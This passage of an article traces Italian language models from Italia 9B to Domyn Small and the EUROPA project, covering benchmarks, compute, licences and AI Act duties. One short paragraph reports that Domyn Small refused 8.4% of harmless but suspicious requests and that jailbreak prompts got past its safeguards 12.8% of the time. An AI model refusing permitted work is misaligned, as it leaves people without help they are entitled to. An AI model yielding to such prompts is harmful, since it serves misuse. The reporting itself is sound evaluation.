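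Italia 9B trailed Llama by 13 points on culture and by nearly 20 on language, where a native model should have had its greatest advantage. Part of the reason is that some questions test grammatical terminology. In one example, candidates must identify which type of complement "56 years old" is in a sentence about Dante's death. A person who speaks perfect Italian can get this wrong, and the test does not measure how well a model writes. Italia 9B was close to guessing on morphology (27%), syntax (31%) and spelling (32%). But it also scored only 43% on synonyms and antonyms, against 70% for Llama, and those questions require vocabulary rather than grammatical terms.

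The strict single-letter answer format also explains little of the gap. Five solved examples added less than one point to Italia 9B's score, and they should have helped much more if the model had often failed to follow the format.

Seveso and colleagues concluded that the native models' training methods and data quality could be much improved. Mercorio, a co-author, was more generous in comments to the news agency 9colonne. "The problem is not the quality of the work done, but the scale," he said, noting that American models have hundreds of billions of parameters and Italian ones 7 to 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B shows that the number of parameters cannot be the main reason. The amount of training is a more likely one, since Meta used more than ten times as much text as iGenius probably did.

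The paper also offers an explanation for why a multilingual model can be good at Italian. Earlier research suggests that only a small share of such a network is specific to one language, and that the lower layers turn each language into a common representation, which later layers process. Knowledge gained from English text would then also be available in Italian, so a model trained on little English text would have less knowledge to draw on.

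Seveso and colleagues warned that people might misuse their results to argue for or against native models. The warning is sensible because no two models in the test differed only in the language of their training text. The closest pair was Llama 3.1 8B and its Italian adaptation, and further training in Italian added 4 points. That supports training on more Italian data, but not training a model from scratch. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* still used ITALIC in May 2026.

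### The medical school entrance exam

*Doctor, Is That You?*, presented by Piperno, Bonfigli and colleagues in September 2025, tested models on 3,301 five-option questions from past entrance exams for Italian medical schools. Biology counts for 23/60 of the mark, chemistry for 15/60, mathematics and physics together for 13/60, logic for 5/60 and general knowledge for 4/60.

A right answer earns 1.5 points and a wrong one costs 0.4. Human candidates can leave a question blank, but the researchers made the models answer everything. If p is the share of right answers, weighted by subject, the score on a 60-question exam is

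S = 60 × [1.5p − 0.4(1 − p)] = 60 × (1.9p − 0.4)

The maximum is 90 and the minimum −24. Guessing gives p = 0.2 and a score of −1.2. To reach 20, the minimum for the national ranking, a candidate needs

p = (20/60 + 0.4) / 1.9 ≈ 0.386

or about 39% of the answers. In 2019 fewer than half of the human candidates managed it, and in 2020 about two-thirds did.

Gemma 2 9B scored 58 to 60 by answering 72 to 74% of the questions correctly. No native Italian model reached 20 under any conditions. Piperno and colleagues list Italia 9B among the models that did poorly despite post-training, but their text gives no separate figure for it. They chose Minerva-7B-instruct as the best of the native group, so Italia 9B did worse than Minerva here, the reverse of their order in ITALIC. Minerva's English text and code may have helped with science, though one exam is weak evidence for that.

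The researchers also counted how often each model chose each answer position. An unbiased model would choose each of the five about 20% of the time, and the general multilingual models came close. The native Italian models typically chose option 2 about 70% of the time, and two of them chose it for every question. Always choosing option 2 scores the same −1.2 as guessing if the right answers are evenly spread. Minerva-7B-instruct still chose option 2 about 40% of the time. This preference suggests that the weaker models often chose without using the content of the options, so their scores don't measure how much biology they had learned.

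The settings may have lowered their scores slightly. Piperno and colleagues left the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into each answer, at its usual value of 1, whereas the ITALIC team set it to zero so that each model always gave its most probable answer. Chance lowers a model's score more when its probabilities are spread across several answers, but this could not explain a gap of about 40 points.

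Piperno and colleagues suggest that training only on Italian may not be enough for an exam that covers several subjects. They add that the multilingual models' advantage may come from larger and more varied training data, not from the number of languages. Gemma 2 supports the second explanation because it is only loosely multilingual. Google trained the nine-billion-parameter version on 8 trillion tokens, mostly in English.

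### Evalita-LLM, the test iGenius helped to write

The fairer test that iGenius had promised, *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025), appeared in February 2025. Three iGenius employees wrote it with researchers from the Bruno Kessler Foundation in Trento and the University of Turin. They objected to translated tests because nobody checks the machine translation properly, the content stays Anglo-American, and the style is not that of native Italian. Their benchmark has ten tasks written in Italian. In six, the model chooses from given options, for example to classify a tweet as positive or negative. In the other four, it writes text, such as a summary of a news article.

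Its best feature is that it puts every task to the model in several different wordings. In trials, one model's score for deciding whether one sentence follows from another ranged from 55% to 70% depending on the wording. The benchmark therefore combines the model's best score with its average:

combined score = best × [1 − (best − average)]

That model had a best score of 0.7025 and an average of 0.5933. These give a combined score of 0.626, which is lower than the best score because the measure penalizes models that do well with only one prompt wording.

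Evalita-LLM could have shown whether Italia 9B did better on native tasks. The February paper names it as one of the models that made such a test necessary, but the results come from six anonymous models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Italia 9B could be one of them, as could many other models of that size. *A Leaderboard for Benchmarking LLMs on Italian* (Magnini, Madeddu and colleagues, 2025) named 23 models that September, but not Italia 9B. Piperno and colleagues imply that they took Italia 9B from the Evalita-LLM leaderboard, so the website may once have listed it.

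The published results do not favour native models in general. With five examples, Gemma 2 9B scored 54.0 and Llama 3.1 8B 50.4, while Velvet-14B scored 43.1 and Minerva-7B-instruct 35.7. These were Italian tasks with Italian content, so the objection to translated tests no longer applied. Velvet did produce the best summaries among models of up to 15 billion parameters. Domyn's own *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Italian language* (2025) states that pre-training on the language of the test does not guarantee more accurate results. A year earlier, the company had cited Italian pre-training when it advertised "unprecedented precision" in the language.

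### Who used the model

Vetere had told the Nexa list that adoption would be the real measure of these models. In November 2025, the Hugging Face page for Italia 9B showed 5,206 downloads over the previous month. That is respectable for a 17-month-old model with a short context window, but it may overstate the number of users, because a single automated test can download the same files many times.

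Other developers made converted and compressed versions of the model. MIND Lab's *Safety-Evaluation-it*, a dataset with 700 rows for each of seven models, includes the Sapienza conversion. The dataset probably belongs to *Uncovering Unsafety Traits in Italian Language Models*, a study in which Rizzi, Magazzù and colleagues tested seven models for unsafe behaviour in Italian, a check that iGenius had left to others.

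Nearly all of these users were researchers who wanted to evaluate the model or make it easier to run. iGenius had built it for banks and public offices, but its model card lists none that used it.

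## What followed Italia 9B, 2025 to 2026

### Italia 10B

iGenius's next model kept the name Italia but contained far less Italian. The company trained Italia 10B from scratch in 2024 and had put it in Nvidia's online catalogue of models by February 2025. Its composition became public only in May 2026, when Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues, in *Domyn-Small*, described it as the starting point for a later model. About 60% of its roughly 9 trillion training tokens were English, 20% were program code and 5% mathematics. Text in more than 50 other languages made up the last 15%.

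Angarano and colleagues do not give Italian's share of that 15%. The non-English text comes to about 1.35 trillion tokens. Even if all of it were Italian, it would only roughly match the amount used to train Italia 9B, and the real amount must be much smaller. When the company later trained the same model further, Italian made up a tenth of the multilingual text. If the share was the same in the earlier training, Italia 10B was trained on about 135 billion tokens of Italian, which is 1.5% of its total and perhaps an eighth of what went into Italia 9B.

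The new model was hardly bigger, despite its name. To cover so many languages, iGenius increased the vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 256,000, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back grew with it:

2 × 256,000 × 4,096 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁹

That is about a fifth of the model's parameters, compared with 6% in Italia 9B. The rest of the network has about 7.7 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the 8 billion in its predecessor. But by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Italia 10B took 5.4 × 10²³ operations, seven to ten times the estimate for Italia 9B.

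iGenius processed the first 6 trillion tokens on Nvidia's DGX Cloud service and the other 3 trillion on 512 of Leonardo's GPUs. The Leonardo part took about 417,000 GPU-hours, or 34 days. During it, the developers lengthened the training passages in steps from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, which gave the model a context window four times as large as Italia 9B's.

NVIDIA lists scores for Italia 10B of 63.5% on MMLU and 84.1% on ARC. Italia 9B scored 42% and 43%, but the two sets of scores are not comparable because iGenius tested Italia 9B on Italian translations, while NVIDIA's figures are for the English originals. The model card for Italia 10B has no Italian results.

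The licence also changed, from MIT to the company's own terms for commercial use. When Giuseppe Attardi posted a link to the new model on the Nexa mailing list, Stefano Maffulli, who then ran the Open Source Initiative, replied in *IGenius Italia 10B* (2025) that its conditions were more restrictive than those of Meta's Llama. He asked why anyone should prefer it to models with very liberal terms, such as Olmo, Granite or DeepSeek R1. He also asked what advantage a model for one industry had over a general model with further training. The second question has more force because most of the new model's training data was ordinary English text and code.

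### What became of the single-language plan

Neither the model card for Italia 10B nor the 2026 report explains why the company stopped training mainly in Italian. Test results may have played a part. iGenius trained the new model before the ITALIC and Evalita-LLM papers appeared, so the only results it could have reacted to were its own scores and the INVALSI ranking of July 2024.

A shortage of Italian text and customers' need for other languages are more likely reasons. Nobody had 9 trillion tokens of good Italian text, and the Sapienza group had gathered about 1.1 trillion for Minerva. iGenius's main customers, banks and insurers, work across borders and write much of their software and many of their contracts in English. The company was also building a much larger multilingual model with Nvidia at the same time, so a small multilingual model could share its tokenizer and data pipeline.

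The company still argued for training on text in local languages. Angarano and colleagues wrote that their later round of training should capture morphology and idiom that are "underrepresented in English-centric web crawls". But the company was now arguing for adding some Italian to a mostly English model.

### Colosseum 355B and the new name

iGenius launched the larger model, Colosseum 355B, with 355 billion parameters, on 16 January 2025 (iGenius, 2025). Nvidia provided a cluster of more than 3,000 H100 GPUs. iGenius intended the model mainly for organisations that wanted to continue its pre-training on their own confidential data and keep the resulting model.

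For that purpose, Colosseum had to fit on hardware a customer could own. Models of the time usually stored each parameter in two bytes, at which Colosseum would have taken up 710 gigabytes. iGenius used an 8-bit format, with one byte per parameter, so the weights take up 355 gigabytes and fit in a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

According to Domyn (2026), Colosseum's pre-training covered 11 trillion tokens, followed by another 2 trillion in the 8-bit format. The total amount of computing was therefore about

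6 × (3.55 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly three times the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, a question that had never come up for Italia 9B. The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, even if the model has an open-source licence. The company can argue that its model is an exception.

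iGenius wrote in the launch announcement that superintelligence "must be decentralized to ensure the future of democracy and open markets". A customer who runs Colosseum on its own server does gain independence from foreign cloud services. iGenius itself had relied on an American company for the chips, the cluster and much of the software.

The company took the name Domyn later in 2025.

### Domyn Large and Domyn Small

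Domyn has built both of its 2026 models from its earlier ones. It made Domyn Large, released in April, by cutting Colosseum down to about 260 billion parameters. It removed ten of Colosseum's 100 layers, narrowed the rest by about a tenth, and trained the smaller network to reproduce the original's output probabilities. A first attempt with only 80 layers lost about 15 percentage points on tests. The final version lost 2.3 on average, with the largest losses in multilingual tasks and coding. Domyn then trained the model further to extend its context window and to make it write out its reasoning before answering.

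Domyn Large is not open in the way Italia 9B was. Domyn's *A reasoning model for mission-critical workloads* lists its licence as "Custom", and Domyn describes access as proprietary, through Microsoft-supported infrastructure. What Domyn calls an Open Enterprise License gives a customer permanent and exclusive ownership of its customised version, including the weights. This is valuable to a bank but gives outside researchers nothing to examine. Stanciuc noted that nobody had independently reproduced the company's comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024.

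Domyn returned to the MIT licence with Domyn Small on 12 May 2026. The model is Italia 10B with another 503 billion tokens of pre-training and much longer post-training. The additional pre-training took 77,000 GPU-hours on Leonardo, less than a fifth of the GPU-hours used there for Italia 10B. Because Domyn had trained the base model itself, it could update it with relatively little compute and choose the new licence.

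Most of the new post-training used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, but it is less suited to judging whether a letter in Italian reads naturally.

Domyn advertised Domyn Small as "going head-to-head with leading peers from the US and China", but its technical report shows the model well behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on two tests. Domyn Small scored 35.7% to Qwen's 90.0% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and 50.0% to 82.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It used about a third as many tokens on reasoning tests, which makes it cheaper to run. Angarano and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the age of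 Italia 10B.

None of the tests in the report is in Italian. The one multilingual test, MGSM, has arithmetic problems in languages such as German, French and Swahili. In 2024 iGenius had objected that existing tests relied too heavily on English to judge its model fairly, but two years later the company, now called Domyn, published results almost entirely from English tests.

The report includes safety measurements, which were missing for Italia 9B. Domyn Small refused 79.5% of a set of harmful requests and 8.4% of harmless ones that looked suspicious. Prompts designed to get around its safeguards succeeded 12.8% of the time. The developers acknowledge that the model had no dedicated safety-tuning stage and that its refusals need more work.

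### Better disclosure

Domyn also published a summary of the training content, as the AI Act requires. In it, Domyn names public collections such as DCLM, FineWeb-2 and The Stack v2 and says that most of the text is English. This is much more detail than the three broad categories iGenius gave for Italia 9B, but still not enough to repeat the training. Domyn says it used synthetic text but still does not name the model that generated it, leaving that space empty.

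iGenius had planned to include the Editoriale Nazionale newspaper archive in future versions. Domyn also declares in the summary that it used no private data from third parties, and the 9.5 trillion tokens it accounts for cover Italia 10B's training too, so neither model was trained on the archive.

Domyn says it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Copyright holders can write to Domyn to have their work removed from the data for future models, but Domyn cannot remove it from a model that people have already downloaded.

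Domyn no longer mentions Italia 9B in its account of its history. Its article on Domyn Large lists Italia 10B and Colosseum as the first models in the family, and its website compares only Domyn Large and Domyn Small. The original download page for Italia 9B was still online in November 2025. If Domyn takes it down, Sapienza NLP can still share its converted copies of the model.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

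The European Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026) asked for a model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters and offered one winner up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for a year. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, 2026). The model must cover all 24 official EU languages and be open source.

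The Commission named no other member of the consortium. Marchandon reported in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn set it up with Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the German research organisation. Sharka told Marchandon that the partners would train the model from scratch and release it within a year. Domyn would not disclose its funding for the project, but listed Abu Dhabi's G42, Eurizon Capital, Rabobank and BNY among its backers.

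The computing award is smaller than it sounds. JUPITER in Germany, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the other machines might add half as much capacity for AI. On that assumption, 2.5% equals about 900 GH200s. If each manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, a year's work comes to

900 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is less than half of what Colosseum took. With this much compute, a conventional model with 400 billion parameters could train on fewer than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used for its smallest Llama 3 in 2024. The consortium will therefore almost certainly use a mixture of experts, as EuroHPC recommended. Such a network uses only a few of its many parts for each token. If a tenth of its parameters were active at a time, it could train on about 47 trillion tokens with the same compute.

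Sharka argued that Europe already has the computing it needs, because training a frontier model takes far less than serving hundreds of millions of users. That comparison is right, but it does not show that this award is enough. Domyn's own planned supercomputer could make up the difference. Stanciuc describes a machine in southern Italy, also named Colosseum, with 5,760 Nvidia chips in 80 systems of 72. The project is the main reason Domyn has borrowed heavily.

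Sharka also promised that the model would be "fully open-source and reproducible". That would meet the standard Giacomo Tesio had set in the Nexa debate, which requires releasing the training data and code. But Domyn also plans to collect data from governments and other institutions, and it could not publish any that are confidential. To keep the promise, the partners would have to use only data they can release.

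Mistral had already released a European open model of this size, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, under the Apache licence in December 2025, two months before the challenge opened. EUROPA would add full coverage of the EU's languages and, if Sharka keeps his promise, public training data. A month after the award, Domyn reported in *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) that Sharka had travelled to Brussels. The company had not released EUROPA by early December, and by Sharka's timetable it has until June 2027.

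### Italia 9B among European models

The table compares Italia 9B with later models built for Italian or for several European languages, and with one adaptation of Llama.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Languages | Training data published? | Licence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italia 9B | 8.5 | Italian, some English | No | MIT | July 2024 (on Hugging Face) |
| Minerva 7B | 7 | Italian and English | Yes, public collections | Apache 2.0 | Late 2024 |
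| EuroLLM-9B | 9 | 35, including all 24 EU languages | Partly | Apache 2.0 | December 2024 |
| Velvet 14B | 14 | Six European languages | No | Apache 2.0 | January 2025 |
| Italia 10B | 10 | Over 50, mostly English | No | Company terms | Early 2025 |
| FastwebMIIA | 7 | Italian and English | No | Open weights | 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Italian SAVA version | About 7 | Italian and English added to Llama | Only for the adaptation | Llama terms | 2025 |
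| Apertus | 8 and 70 | Over 1,000 | Yes | Apache 2.0 | September 2025 |
| EngGPT2 | 16, of which 3 active | Italian, English and others | Not in full | Open weights | 2026 |
| Domyn Small | 10 | Over 50, mostly English | Sources named | MIT | May 2026 |

The Italian companies Almawave and Engineering built Velvet and EngGPT2, respectively. ETH Zurich, EPFL and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre built Apertus.

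Italia 9B and Minerva are the clearest attempts at a model for one national language. Sapienza NLP's *Minerva LLMs* presents its models as the first family pre-trained from scratch on Italian. Cineca had made a similar claim for Modello Italia in January 2024, but Sapienza released its first small Minerva models that April, before iGenius released anything. Minerva and all the later models in the table are less dominated by Italian than Italia 9B was.

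EuroLLM and Apertus each cover many languages in one model, so countries can share the cost and a small language can benefit from what the model learns from larger ones. But each language gets a smaller part of the training text and the vocabulary. This does not seem to have mattered much for Italian. EuroLLM-9B scored about 57% on the Italian version of MMLU, against 42% for Italia 9B.

Those two figures come from different developers. iGenius tested a post-trained model with five solved examples before each question, and the translation, the prompt and the method of extracting answers can all change a score. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though multilingual Llama 3.1 8B also beat Italia 9B on ITALIC, where both models had the same setup.

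Adapting a foreign model is the cheapest option, and the group behind Minerva has tried it too. With two institutes of Italy's National Research Council, it produced Featherless' *Llama-3.1-8B-Italian-SAVA-instruct* (2026). The researchers replaced Llama's vocabulary with Minerva's and continued the training on Italian and English text. Llama has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Minerva about 33,000, so the change also makes the model smaller:

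2 × (128,256 − 32,768) × 4,096 ≈ 0.8 × 10⁹

The adapted model has roughly 10% fewer parameters and needs fewer tokens for an Italian sentence. This removes one of the main technical arguments for pre-training from scratch, since an adapted model can have an Italian tokenizer too. The model still depends on Meta, whose licence applies and whose training data are private.

### December 2026

Developers in Italy are still training their own models. Sapienza's MinarvaE, from November 2026, has 20 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Minerva 7B. Larger European projects have mostly chosen to cover many languages. In *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, OpenEuroLLM promises to publish its data and its training and testing code. The project has trained a nine-billion-parameter model named Prelude and moved on to one with 32 billion, using several of Europe's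 public supercomputers.

Governments have also moved closer to Attardi's idea of a CERN for AI. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports an agreement to create a European Future AI Lab, a joint venture with private companies that will start with more than a billion euros in funding. It should open in the second quarter of 2027, around the time Domyn has promised to release the EUROPA model.
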